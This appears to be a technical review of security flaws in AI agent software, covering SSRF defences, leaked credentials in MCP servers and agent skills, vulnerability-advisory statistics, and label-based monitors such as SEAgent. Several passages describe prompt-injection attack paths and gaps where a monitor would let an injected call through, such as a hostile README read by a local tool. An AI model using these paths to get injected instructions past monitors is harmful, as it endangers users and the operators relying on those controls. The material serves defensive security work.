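The new function had the same weakness as the second guard above. It looked up the hostname once, compared the result with a blocklist and returned the original URL unchanged, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-62240 Detail* (2026). An attacker could get past it with a redirect or DNS rebinding. The flaw's severity score was 8.3 out of 10.

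CrewAI fixed the redirect bypass in version 1.15.1 on June 26. On August 19, more than four months after the first repair, version 1.15.17 applied the checks to every redirect and to the address the tool actually connects to. An auditor who finds a function called `validate_url` should therefore still read the code that runs after it returns.

### A limit outside the tool

The soundest design adds a limit that the agent's code can't bypass, such as an *egress proxy*, a separate program that makes outbound requests on the agent's behalf. The proxy looks up each hostname, refuses internal addresses and connects to the address it checked. If a site redirects the agent, the new request also goes through the proxy. The Model Context Protocol guidance names Smokescreen as an example.

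Some libraries ignore proxy settings, so the operator also needs a network rule that lets the agent connect only to the proxy. The rule also covers browsers and tools that a developer adds later. The proxy should then do the connection-time check, because the tool connects only to the proxy's address.

A smaller project can skip the proxy, keep the third version of `fetch_page` and add a firewall rule that blocks private address ranges and the metadata service. Syed recommends both layers. If the agent needs an internal database, the rule can allow that one address and port, preferably for a separate tool that can't fetch anything else.

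A list of permitted hosts can further restrict a tool that has only a few legitimate destinations. The mcp-atlassian server connects agents to the workplace software Jira and Confluence, so it rarely needs the rest of the web. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* showed that an attacker without a login could go from SSRF in this server to running code in two web requests. Version 0.17.0 of the server added address checks and an optional list of permitted domains.

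These rules are harder to apply on a laptop, where the user's own programs need the local services. Running the fetch tool in a container helps, because 127.0.0.1 then normally refers to the container itself. But the container can usually still reach the rest of the private network, so it needs the firewall rule too.

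## How do passwords and keys end up in agent code, and how are they found?

An agent needs a key for its language model, and usually another for each service its tools use, such as email or a database. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% require credentials. About 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password.

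These keys leak in two ways. If a developer writes a key into a file and publishes the file, everyone who reads the repository has the developer's key. A program can also print its key while running, which exposes the key of whoever runs it, but only to attackers who can see the logs or the agent's conversation. In that case, the repository itself may contain no secret.

### Keys that anyone can read

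Some developers leave a key in the source code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes two MCP servers that shipped with working keys. One of the keys, stored in plaintext, was for Google's Gemini models, and strangers could use it at the owner's expense.

Some owners of MCP servers listed in the directory mcp.so pasted their own GitHub tokens into the sample configurations they published for users. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found nine of these tokens in 5,659 configurations, and five still worked in July 2025. The owners kept their code on GitHub, so an attacker could have used a token to tamper with the server's code.

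Users also put passwords and keys in the configuration files that tell an agent which MCP servers to start. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, including 2,117 that worked. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, partly blames setup guides that recommend pasting keys into the file.

A default signing secret is easier to overlook. After a login, many servers give the user a signed token identifying them, and then trust any token with a valid signature. Anyone who knows the signing secret can therefore forge a token for any user. PraisonAI's platform package used `dev-secret-change-me` if the operator hadn't set a secret, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47410* (2026). The package's safety check worked only if the operator had changed a setting from its default, "dev". (A second advisory,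 GitLab's *GHSA-cwj8-7gp2-ggcw* (2026), covers the same default, so a simple count of advisories would include it twice.) Flowise, a visual builder for agents, had a similar flaw before version 3.1.0. Its defaults included `auth_token`, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56271* (2026).

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-479* (2026) gives the standard repair, which is to refuse to start while the secret is still the default. It is simpler to have no default:

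```python
# Flawed: everyone who reads this file knows the fallback
SECRET = os.environ.get("SIGNING_SECRET", "change-me")

# Repaired: the program stops if the operator has set no secret
SECRET = os.environ["SIGNING_SECRET"]
```

Some keys become public only when a developer builds a web interface. The build tool packs the program's files into a JavaScript bundle, and a careless setup copies keys into it from the developer's environment. Every visitor's browser downloads the bundle, so anyone who visits can read the keys. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% were in such bundles. The study covered websites of all kinds, but an agent's chat page has the same problem if it calls a model directly from the browser. A scan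 of the repository would miss these keys, so an audit should include the built files. Developers can fix the problem by keeping the key on a server and having the browser call that server.

### Keys that a running agent gives away

This invented tool reads its key from the environment, as it should, and then prints it:

```python
headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["BILLING_KEY"]}

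print("Requesting invoice", number, headers)   # Flawed: prints the key
print("Requesting invoice", number)            # Repaired
```

When an ordinary program prints a key, the key ends up in a terminal or a log file. Many agent frameworks also capture what a tool prints and add it to the model's input. The model can then repeat the key in an answer or pass it to another tool, perhaps because it is following instructions on a web page. In an MCP server, return values and error messages also reach the model.

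Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, searched 10,655 MCP servers for such leaks. Their taint analysis treats the secret as the source and a log, return value or outgoing request as the sink, which is the reverse of a search for injection flaws. Their scanner flagged 1,317 servers (12.4%), some only for logging personal data such as email addresses. It found 1,110 servers that print or log credentials, nearly four times as many as the 293 with a hard-coded secret.

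Yan and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192, a precision of 96%. The check covered only flagged servers, so it doesn't measure how many leaks the scanner missed. They also define leaks rather broadly. One example is a server that puts its Brave search key in a request header, apparently to use Brave's search service, which is the key's intended use. But the rule for secrets in outgoing data flagged only 43 servers, so it hardly affects the total.

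### Leaks in 17,022 agent skills

A skill bundles written instructions for an agent with optional scripts. The major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*).

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied one of these marketplaces, SkillsMP. They took a snapshot of its 170,226 skills on February 12, 2026, drew a stratified random sample of 17,022, and narrowed it down in three steps:

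1. A keyword search, followed by an analysis of the instructions and code, left 3,156 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in a sandbox stocked with fake keys. They gave it an ordinary task three times, and three times they hid hostile instructions in the content it had to read. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run.
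3. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They judged 907 harmless, because a skill that sends a key to the service it names is doing its job. They classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious.

That makes 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The careless ones had 1,371 issues between them:

| How the credential leaked | Issues | Skills |
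| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed, logged or returned in a response | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hard-coded in source, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passed insecurely, for example on a command line | 110 | 77 |
| Left behind in temporary files, caches or shell history | 5 | 5 |

A skill can appear in more than one row. Printing and logging are the most common causes here too. For example, one Google Workspace skill printed the user's OAuth tokens. The paper's total of 1,708 issues isn't a count of leaked keys, because it includes 337 issues in malicious skills, and most of those issues were backdoors or disguised code.

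Most cases (76.3%) involved the instructions and the code together, so a scanner that reads only code would miss the part in the instructions. The true share of affected skills may be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis lost track of a secret once a program had copied it into another variable, and it relied on keywords for languages other than Python and JavaScript.

Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills exploitable, meaning that fake keys leaked in the sandbox. They don't report how many of the real hard-coded keys still worked. They also say that these leaks happened during normal execution, which seems to conflict with their own classification, because 237 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and needed hostile text to count as exploitable.

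After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hard-coded credentials. However, credentials deleted from the original repositories remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository.

### Is AI-written code to blame?

In the skills study, about 72% of the cases of hard-coded credentials had commit messages that pointed to an AI coding assistant. The study gives no comparable figure for skills without hard-coded credentials, so the high share may only reflect how many skill developers use assistants.

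GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with the help of Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. It warns against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to publish. The projects may also differ, because an application that calls several AI services has more keys to leak.

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 complete ten unfinished pieces of web software, ten times in each of four languages, for 2,000 samples. Hard-coded credentials made up 7.2% of all weaknesses detected in Python, 17.7% in JavaScript, 18.5% in Go and 27.8% in Java. These figures don't show what share of programs contained hard-coded credentials, and one of the ten tasks was designed to test for them.

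Many of the credentials were placeholders such as `yourpassword`, which expose nothing, but a developer may replace one with a real password and publish the file. The study makes it plausible that AI assistance contributes to the problem in agent code, but it doesn't measure how much, because none of its tasks was an agent project.

### How a scanner recognizes a secret

Zhang and colleagues describe three stages in Agent Audit's secret scanner. The first compares the text with more than 40 patterns for known formats, such as Amazon's access key IDs, which often begin with `AKIA`. Other patterns match login tokens and database addresses, which can contain a password.

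Next, the scanner measures each match's *Shannon entropy* and discards matches that look too regular to be random. It also ignores some lines that only declare a field with a name like `api_key`. Last, it checks the file's location and assigns lower confidence to matches in example files and test fixtures (made-up data for tests).

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the characters in a piece of text are distributed. In bits per character, it is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the different characters, where *p* is each character's share of the text.

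The word `changeme` has eight letters. Six of them occur once, so each has a share of 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. The letter "e" occurs twice and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The total is 6 × 0.375 + 0.5 = 2.75 bits. Hexadecimal text uses only 16 symbols, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Random hexadecimal keys usually score a little less, because some symbols turn up more often than others by chance.

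The gap between 2.75 and 4 looks comfortable, but other strings fall inside it or on the wrong side:

| Text | Bits per character | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `changeme` | 2.75 | Usually a placeholder, sometimes a real password |
| `your-api-key-here` | 3.29 | A placeholder |
| `dev-secret-change-me` | 3.40 | PraisonAI's default signing secret |
| `0123456789abcdef` | 4.00 | A made-up test value |

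PraisonAI's secret could give access to a running server, but it looks like a placeholder and has a similarly low entropy score. A rule that ignores text containing "change-me" would also miss it. Short passwords are hard to detect by entropy even when they are random, because eight characters can't score above log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A cutoff high enough to reject `your-api-key-here` would therefore reject every eight-character password.

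Entropy produces false alarms because it ignores the order of the characters, so the counting sequence in the last row gets the maximum score. Checksums and commit identifiers also score high, though they aren't secret. TruffleHog, the scanner Demir and colleagues used, treated any string of 40 hexadecimal characters as a possible GitHub token and found 1.9 million candidates, of which 119 worked. Telegram's tokens have a much more distinctive format, and 186 of 219 candidates worked.

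File context can lead a scanner to flag fake credentials or miss real ones. Test fixtures contain many fake keys, but the nine GitHub tokens on mcp.so were real and appeared in configuration examples. The one credential that Agent Audit missed in its own test set was in a Markdown file, a format mostly used for documentation.

Some scanners also test whether a key works by sending the provider a request that changes nothing. This removes most false alarms, but a scanner can't easily test the password of a database on a private network. GitGuardian estimates that teams miss 46% of critical secrets if they prioritize only confirmed keys.

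Testers can find leaks from a running agent by planting fake keys with unique markers and searching for them in everything the agent outputs. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenClaw and two related agents in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They checked nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, stored memory and the log of the agent's central process.

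### Why deleting the line is not enough

Version control keeps every earlier version of a file, so anyone with access to the repository can still find a deleted key. Forks and archived web pages may also hold copies. A scan before the first commit catches a key while deleting it is still enough. After publication, the owner has to *rotate* the key by creating a new one, switching the program to it and revoking the old one with the provider. The owner should also check the provider's records for unexplained use. If a powerful key is already public, revoking it first is safer, even if this causes an outage.

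Many owners delete an exposed credential without revoking it. Demir and colleagues notified the operators of about 1,700 websites, and within two weeks the number of credentials exposed on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. The number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and after nearly six months it was 660. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

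The new key should stay out of the repository. It can be stored in an environment variable instead, but any code in the agent's process can read that variable, and so can a tool that lists the machine's settings. *MCP-38* (2026) recommends a secrets manager, a service that stores keys and releases them only to authorized programs. It also recommends short-lived tokens, automatic rotation and limits on which components can read credentials.

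A stricter design keeps the key away from the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes an approach in which the model requests an action and a separate vault makes the call with the key. The model can't repeat a key it has never received, but an attacker may still trick it into requesting a harmful call. The key should therefore allow only what the tool needs, so a tool that looks up invoices should not have a key that can also issue refunds.

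## Which vulnerability classes appear most often in public advisories?

Command injection and code injection are the most common vulnerabilities in most collections of advisories about agent software. In OpenClaw, however, the largest category is authorization bypass, which lets people do things without permission. The collections cover different projects, and researchers chose the records in different ways, so some of the disagreement comes from how the vulnerabilities were counted.

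### Four sets of records

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisory database for records from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention terms such as `llm`, `langchain` or `mcp`. They found 295 advisories covering 99 CWE types. Code injection (CWE-94) was the most common with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) with 22 each. Unsafe deserialization is the problem described earlier with Python's `pickle`. Because the search relied on keywords, 35 of the 295 advisories concern packages unrelated to language models.

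*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 CVE records, disclosed through February 2026, that matched "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging and Linux drivers, and only 24 records passed the researchers' checks. Of these, seven are command injection, five are path traversal (a file path that leads outside the permitted folder), and four are what the researchers call remote code execution.

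Also in February 2026, Shi, Fu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, searched the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for "MCP". They kept 35 flaws in open-source servers and added 18 from GitHub issue reports, for a total of 53 flaws in 45 servers. Command injection accounts for 27 of the flaws.

The two MCP sets draw on nearly the same records, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The results also depend heavily on which flaws each study included. Shi and colleagues kept 35 server flaws from their database search, while He and colleagues ended up with 11, plus 13 flaws in clients and development kits. The smaller set contains no SSRF flaws, although the larger study's main example is a 2025 SSRF flaw in mcp-markdownify-server.

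The last set is the 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected to test scanners. OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had assigned the CWE labels. Authorization bypass (CWE-863) is the most common, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal (31), command injection (30), the vaguer category of improper access control (21), and SSRF (20).

| Class | LLM packages (295) | MCP software (24) | MCP servers (53) | OpenClaw (446) |
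| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command injection | 7.5–13.9% | 29.2% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 8.1% | 16.7% | 3.8% | At most 0.9% |
| Path traversal | 6.1% | 20.8% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Access control | At most 3.7% per CWE type | 8.3% | 11.3% | 32.7% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 7.5% | None listed | None listed | At most 0.9% |
| SSRF | At most 3.7% | None listed | 5.7% | 4.5% |
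| Hard-coded credentials | At most 3.7% | 4.2% | None listed | At most 0.9% |

"At most" marks classes that were too small for the published lists, which cover the top ten types for LLM packages and types with at least five advisories for OpenClaw. (The MCP sets also include six cases of DNS rebinding between them, some of which may be the same flaw. Here a hostile web page uses the trick to reach an MCP server on the visitor's own machine.)

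The first column gives a range for command injection because CWE has two entries for it, and one advisory can carry both. CWE-77 occurs 22 times and CWE-78 occurs 19 times. If fewer than 17 advisories carry both, command injection is more common than code injection (CWE-94), which ranks first only because the command injection count is split between two entries.

Access control is split into even more types. The OpenClaw figure combines six CWE types, including missing authorization, missing authentication and record numbers that users can change to reach someone else's data. Each of the six could occur up to 11 times among the LLM packages without making the top ten. Part of the contrast between OpenClaw and the LLM packages may therefore come from comparing a family of types with single types.

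### Why access control leads in OpenClaw

The most common vulnerability classes seem to depend mainly on the kind of project. A typical MCP server passes a tool's arguments to a command, a file operation or a database, so its developer has many chances to make an injection mistake. In the 45 servers that Shi and colleagues studied, 40 of the 53 flaws take effect when an agent calls a tool.

OpenClaw also has to check who is allowed to give it instructions. It accepts messages from 15 platforms and passes them through a central gateway, which checks connections and permissions. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 OpenClaw advisories by component. Just over half involve the gateway (121) or the connections to messaging platforms (119). The messaging code repeatedly identified permitted senders by details that can change on the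 platform. Each platform had its own version of the check, so the same mistake could recur across platforms.

The difference in programming language is a weaker explanation. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, while 162 of the advisories for LLM packages concern Python packages, but access-control flaws are also common in recent Python advisories. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa analyzed 1,352 advisories for Python packages from the first half of 2026 on behalf of Safety, a company that sells vulnerability data. About a third of the 347 advisories for AI tools concern access-control flaws, a share similar to OpenClaw's, and only 8% concern code injection.

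One project, PraisonAI, accounts for 120 of the 347 advisories, which weakens that comparison. Costa recalculated the growth in AI advisories without PraisonAI, but not the share of each vulnerability class.

Programming language probably helps explain how often unsafe deserialization appears. It ranks near the top for LLM packages, most of which are in Python, but accounts for fewer than five advisories in OpenClaw. Python's `pickle` makes the mistake easy, and libraries that run language models often load large saved files.

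### Advisories follow attention

A coordinated audit produced OpenClaw's first wave of 73 advisories. In a February 2026 snapshot of 190 advisories, the largest group (24%) concerned the component that filters shell commands. More researchers then joined in, and of the 280 advisories that followed by mid-April, 11% concerned the command filter, while 59% concerned the gateway and the messaging connections. Which component appeared weakest therefore depended on when the advisories were counted.

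The lead of authorization bypass looks steadier than that. Zhang and colleagues split their advisories at April 1, 2026, and the figures on either side can be turned into shares:

| Class | Before April 1 (229) | From April 1 (217) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorization bypass | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Path traversal | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Command injection | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| SSRF | 5.7% | 3.2% |

Authorization bypass's share hardly changed as other people joined the auditing, while path traversal's share fell by more than two thirds. If authorization bypass had led only because of what one group of auditors happened to examine, its share should have changed too. This supports the idea that OpenClaw's design produces authorization flaws, but OpenClaw is a single project, and later researchers may have looked for flaws like the ones already published.

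Disclosure can be uneven. GitHub's database gained 38 advisories for PraisonAI on June 18, 2026 alone. Costa sees signs of a systematic audit because many of the reports trace a value from source to sink in the same style, with line numbers. All 120 of the project's advisories list a fixed version.

An advisory count measures how many flaws people have found, reported and published, not how common those flaws are in agent projects. A project with no advisories may be well written, or nobody may have audited it. To estimate prevalence, researchers have to examine a sample of projects whether or not anyone has reported a flaw in them, as large repository scans try to do.

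Some published flaws also never reach the databases that researchers search. In Costa's data, 20% of the AI advisories have no CVE number, compared with 10% of the others. A third of the flaws in Shi and colleagues' final set, 18 in all, came from GitHub issues and were missing from their NVD results.

Projects differ in how many related flaws they group into one advisory. OpenClaw's command filter was designed to identify a command from its text alone. Researchers defeated this approach in several ways, including line breaks inside a command and abbreviated option names, and the single design flaw led to a family of advisories. Another project might have covered them all in one.

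### What wrong and vague labels do to the counts

Nong and colleagues audited the CWE labels of 15,556 CVEs in open-source software, published between 2017 and 2026. Their tool uses language models to read each flaw's description, advisory, patch and code, and to propose a label. A separate model then judges any disagreement with the NVD. The results were as follows:

- In 49.7% of cases, the NVD's label was the same as the tool's.
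- In 31.4%, the labels differed but the NVD's was defensible, for example because it was broader.
- In 3.6%, the evidence contradicted the NVD's label.
- In the remaining 15.3%, the NVD was right and the tool was wrong.

Two of the researchers then reviewed all 564 apparent contradictions by hand and confirmed 434 of them as errors.

In one confirmed labeling error, the NVD assigned CWE-943, which covers flaws in data queries, to a flaw in an ordinary program that made no query (CVE-2026-28211). The program passed text from a log file to Python's `eval`, so a crafted log file could run code. The developers replaced `eval` with a function that parses the text without running it, so the right label is CWE-95, eval injection. Counts based on the NVD's label would miss one eval injection and include one query injection too many.

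Other labeling errors raise one class's count without lowering another's. An AI chat client didn't sanitize a model's answers before displaying them, which allowed cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in a web page (CVE-2024-25639). The NVD record gives this flaw two correct labels and a third for command injection, although the flaw involves no command.

Labeling errors are too rare to explain the gap in OpenClaw between authorization bypass (77 cases) and path traversal (31). The audit included 102 OpenClaw CVEs and found a contradictory label on only one. In the set of LLM packages, however, code injection leads by just two occurrences. An error rate of 3.6% would affect about 11 of those 295 advisories, enough to change which class ranks first.

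Vague labels are a bigger problem when counting a specific flaw. The tool exactly matched 86% of the NVD's SSRF labels but only 50% of its code injection labels. SSRF has one obvious entry in the catalogue, whereas an eval flaw can reasonably be classified as either eval injection or the broader code injection, as happened with Semantic Kernel and Langroid. Counts of SSRF are therefore more dependable than counts of eval injection.

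For authorization bypass, exact agreement was only 26%, but the evidence contradicted just 1.2% of the labels. In 40% of these cases the tool was wrong. The types of access-control failure seem hard to tell apart, for software and perhaps for people, so their combined total is more useful than the count for any one type.

Label quality also depends on who assigned the CVE number. GitHub assigned almost half of the CVEs in the audit, and 46% of their labels matched exactly. For Wordfence, a security company that assigned far fewer, the figure was 84%.

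Researchers who create their own categories have a similar problem. He and colleagues label four flaws "remote code execution", which describes what an attacker achieves but not how. They file a Flowise flaw under unauthorized access because the program didn't properly check who could run commands (CVE-2025-8943), but they file a LibreChat flaw under command injection while also listing weak access control among its causes (CVE-2026-22252). Each decision is defensible, but with only 24 flaws, moving one changes a class's share by four percentage points.

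### Where hard-coded credentials rank

Hard-coded credentials rank near the bottom in all four sets. The MCP set of 24 contains one case, a shared secret in Arcade MCP (CVE-2025-66454). The set of 53 server flaws has no category for them. They fall outside the top ten for LLM packages and account for fewer than five OpenClaw advisories.

Hard-coded credentials are rare in advisories for other software too. In the audit by Nong and colleagues, only 106 of the 15,556 CVEs (0.7%) fall into CWE's credentials group, which also includes problems such as weak password storage.

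Advisories probably undercount hard-coded credentials. An advisory is mainly a way to tell users which versions of a program are dangerous and which version to install instead. If a developer publishes a private key by mistake, users have nothing to upgrade. The developer revokes the key, often without telling anyone, and no advisory appears. The hard-coded credentials that do appear in advisories tend to be default secrets that put every installation at risk, like those in PraisonAI and Flowise.

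An advisory about a program that prints a key to a log may be labelled information exposure (CWE-200) rather than hard-coded credentials. OpenClaw has ten advisories with the CWE-200 label. Studies of MCP servers and agent skills found keys leaked through logs far more often than keys in source code.

The way researchers select advisories can also exclude hard-coded credentials. Zhang and colleagues needed JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan, so they dropped 26 advisories whose fixes changed only other kinds of file, such as documentation and configuration. Developers often leave keys in such files, but the researchers don't report what the 26 flaws were.

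The low rank of hard-coded secrets in advisories is a poor reason to skip searching for them, because few of the MCP servers already mentioned for containing such secrets are likely ever to get an advisory.

### Do language models bring a new kind of weakness?

The most frequent types are ones that web developers have dealt with for decades, and the known fixes still work. There is apparently no new type of weakness in the code itself. Shifat and colleagues write that "no distinct LLM-specific implementation weakness emerges" from their advisories.

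This finding is partly built into the method. Whoever labels an advisory has to choose from an existing catalogue, and very few of its entries are specific to AI. A new kind of mistake would probably end up under an old number. The researchers recognized that CWE labels leave out the model's part in an attack, so they also read 100 of the advisories and sorted them by OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. An advisory could have more than one risk:

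- 44 involved the supply chain, meaning third-party models, data, tools or libraries.
- 20 involved excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than is safe.
- 18 involved prompt injection.

Seven advisories involved prompt injection together with excessive agency and careless handling of the model's output, which is roughly the path the hotel-finder attack took.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) counted the flaws that an attacker can exploit only by going through a language model. Five researchers manually reviewed 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components and found 41 such flaws. That is 1.4% of all the records, but 35% of the 116 related to language models. The researchers left out unclear cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

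Most of those 41 flaws are familiar security mistakes that involve a model's output. In 20 of them, the program ran code or an expression that the model had written. Another seven involved database queries written by the model, and seven more involved its choice of tools or arguments. Four types of injection account for about two thirds of the labels. Just over half of the flaws (51%) are rated critical, perhaps because many of these programs run whatever the model writes.

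The 75 flaws in LLM software that can be exploited without a model look much like those in any other software. One example is an SSRF flaw in LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to different language models, where an attacker could set the address directly in a request (CVE-2024-6587). In mcp-markdownify-server, which also had an SSRF flaw, the address came from the model. A CWE label for SSRF doesn't record this difference, so someone has to read the advisories one by one to find out how many published flaws are open to prompt injection.

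## Why does label-based access control miss these flaws?

Label-based access control allows or refuses an agent's actions based on security labels on the data, tools or agents involved. These labels are unrelated to the CWE labels on advisories. One label might mark web pages as untrusted, and another might mark a payment tool as highly sensitive. A rule could then forbid payments once the agent has read an untrusted page. A program called a *monitor* checks each tool call against the rules before the handler runs.

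Label-based access control mainly defends against prompt injection, and it is promising because its rules hold even if an attacker has completely misled the model. But the monitor relies on labels that someone has assigned to each tool, usually based on the tool's description. It never examines the handler's code, where eval injection and SSRF happen.

### How SEAgent reaches a decision

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, present a monitor called SEAgent. It gives every tool five labels, which stay the same while the agent runs. The last column applies the published criteria to the `fetch_page` tool from earlier:

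| Label | Possible values | `fetch_page` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object: what the tool acts on | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | EXTERNAL |
| Action: what it does | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | READ |
| Sensitivity: how much harm it could do | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | LOW |
| Integrity: whether its output may contain hostile text | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | UNFILTERED |
| Privacy: whether its output may contain personal data | GENERAL, PERSONAL | GENERAL |

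The labels sort all tools into at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 kinds. Databases get only the last two labels, and agents get only the integrity label.

While the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Each policy specifies a path through this graph, a condition on the labels along the path, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. For example, one policy denies a call if unfiltered output from an external tool has flowed, directly or indirectly, to a moderate- or high-sensitivity tool that can write or execute. SEAgent checks policies from most to least specific and applies the first match. If none matches, it allows the call.

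In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user installs a web browser agent from an unknown developer. Hidden instructions in the agent make it send a smart lock agent a request to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and would comply. But the graph now has a path from an UNFILTERED agent to `UnlockDoor`, a HIGH sensitivity tool. A policy forbids such paths, so SEAgent blocks the call without checking whether the message was malicious.

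### Labels that travel with the data

SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead labels pieces of text, a method known as information-flow control. In the simplest version, each piece is labelled trusted or untrusted, and public or private.

When the model combines several pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. For example, anything the model produces from a stranger's note on a bank transaction (untrusted and public) and the user's balance (trusted and private) is untrusted and private. Each tool limits the labels it accepts, and a payment tool might accept only trusted input. If a call exceeds the limit, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

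A model normally reads its entire history before each step, so one untrusted web page would soon make everything untrusted. To avoid this, RTBAS uses either a second language model or a small neural network to estimate which parts of the history the next step depends on. It computes a label from those parts and hides any text with a more restrictive label. A wrong estimate can spoil the task, but it doesn't weaken the protection, because the model can't use text that RTBAS has hidden.

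Label-based access control, as in RTBAS, is a form of taint analysis, but it follows text from one tool to the next and stops where a call enters the handler. A code scanner like Agent Audit starts at that point and follows the argument to `eval` or a shell.

### Where the labels come from

Ji and colleagues write that, ideally, developers or providers who know a tool's internals should label it. Their benchmarks rarely included those details, so they had OpenAI's o1 model label each tool from a JSON description and had people correct the labels.

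The model's labels for 80 tools agreed with human labels at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, though agreement was only 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as LOW, while people chose MODERATE because the tool could lead to phishing sites. Overall, the model and the people interpreted the descriptions in much the same way, but neither had the code, so they could agree on a label and both be wrong about what the code does.

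In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers only a few optional annotations for tools and advises clients not to trust the tools. They propose requiring every MCP server to declare what its tools can do, whether the data is confidential and whether the output is trustworthy.

Compulsory labels would fill many gaps, but they wouldn't reveal most injection flaws, because a label describes what the developer meant the tool to do. A developer who doesn't realize that a filename can start a program will honestly label the tool as a file tool.

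Designs also differ in how they treat a missing label. RTBAS treats unlabeled text as public and trusted, the most permissive setting. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats the label of such text as unknown, and a check that depends on the label fails unless an approved procedure can supply it. *APPA*'s approach is safer for tools that nobody has labeled, but it makes no difference when a label is present and wrong.

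### Same label, same decision

Here are two invented versions of a tool that writes a file:

```python
# Flawed: the shell parses the path
@tool
def write_file(path: str, text: str) -> str:
    """Write text to a file."""
    subprocess.run("cat > " + path, shell=True, input=text, text=True)
    return "saved"
```

# Repaired: no shell
@tool
def write_file(path: str, text: str) -> str:
    """Write text to a file."""
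    Path(path).write_text(text)
    return "saved"
```

The safe and flawed versions of the tool have the same name, description and arguments, so anyone labeling them from that information will give them the same labels. In SEAgent these would be LOCAL, WRITE and probably MODERATE. The monitor's decision depends on the labels and the graph of earlier steps, and neither changes when one version replaces the other, so it will allow both or refuse both. Allowing them leaves the flaw open to attack, while refusing them may deprive the agent of a safe tool.

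SEAgent's policies can also name a particular tool or compare its arguments with a text pattern. These checks don't distinguish the two versions either, because both have the same name and would receive the same arguments. A good pattern might still reject a hostile path, which would protect both versions.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw like this in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop and has about 11,000 GitHub stars. Its `computer_write_file` tool takes a file's path and contents. The handler inserts the path, unchecked and unquoted, into shell commands that run with administrator rights. A crafted path could therefore start any program with full control of bytebot's container. The paper describes the flaw as "invisible from the tool description alone".

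SEAgent's published policies would stop some attacks on such a tool. If the agent had just read a hostile web page, the policy on external, unfiltered output would block the file write. However, that policy covers only tools labeled EXTERNAL. If the hostile path were in the README of a project the user had already downloaded, the agent would read it with a LOCAL tool, no policy would match, and SEAgent would allow the call. It would also allow the call if the user had pasted in the text.

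### Four flaws and what the monitor does with them

The calculator from earlier, which passes its input to `eval`, would probably get the label LOW because its description mentions only arithmetic. Three of the four policies in Ji and colleagues' evaluation never block a LOW tool, and the fourth applies only to sending email. Text from an untrusted page could therefore reach `eval` through the calculator.

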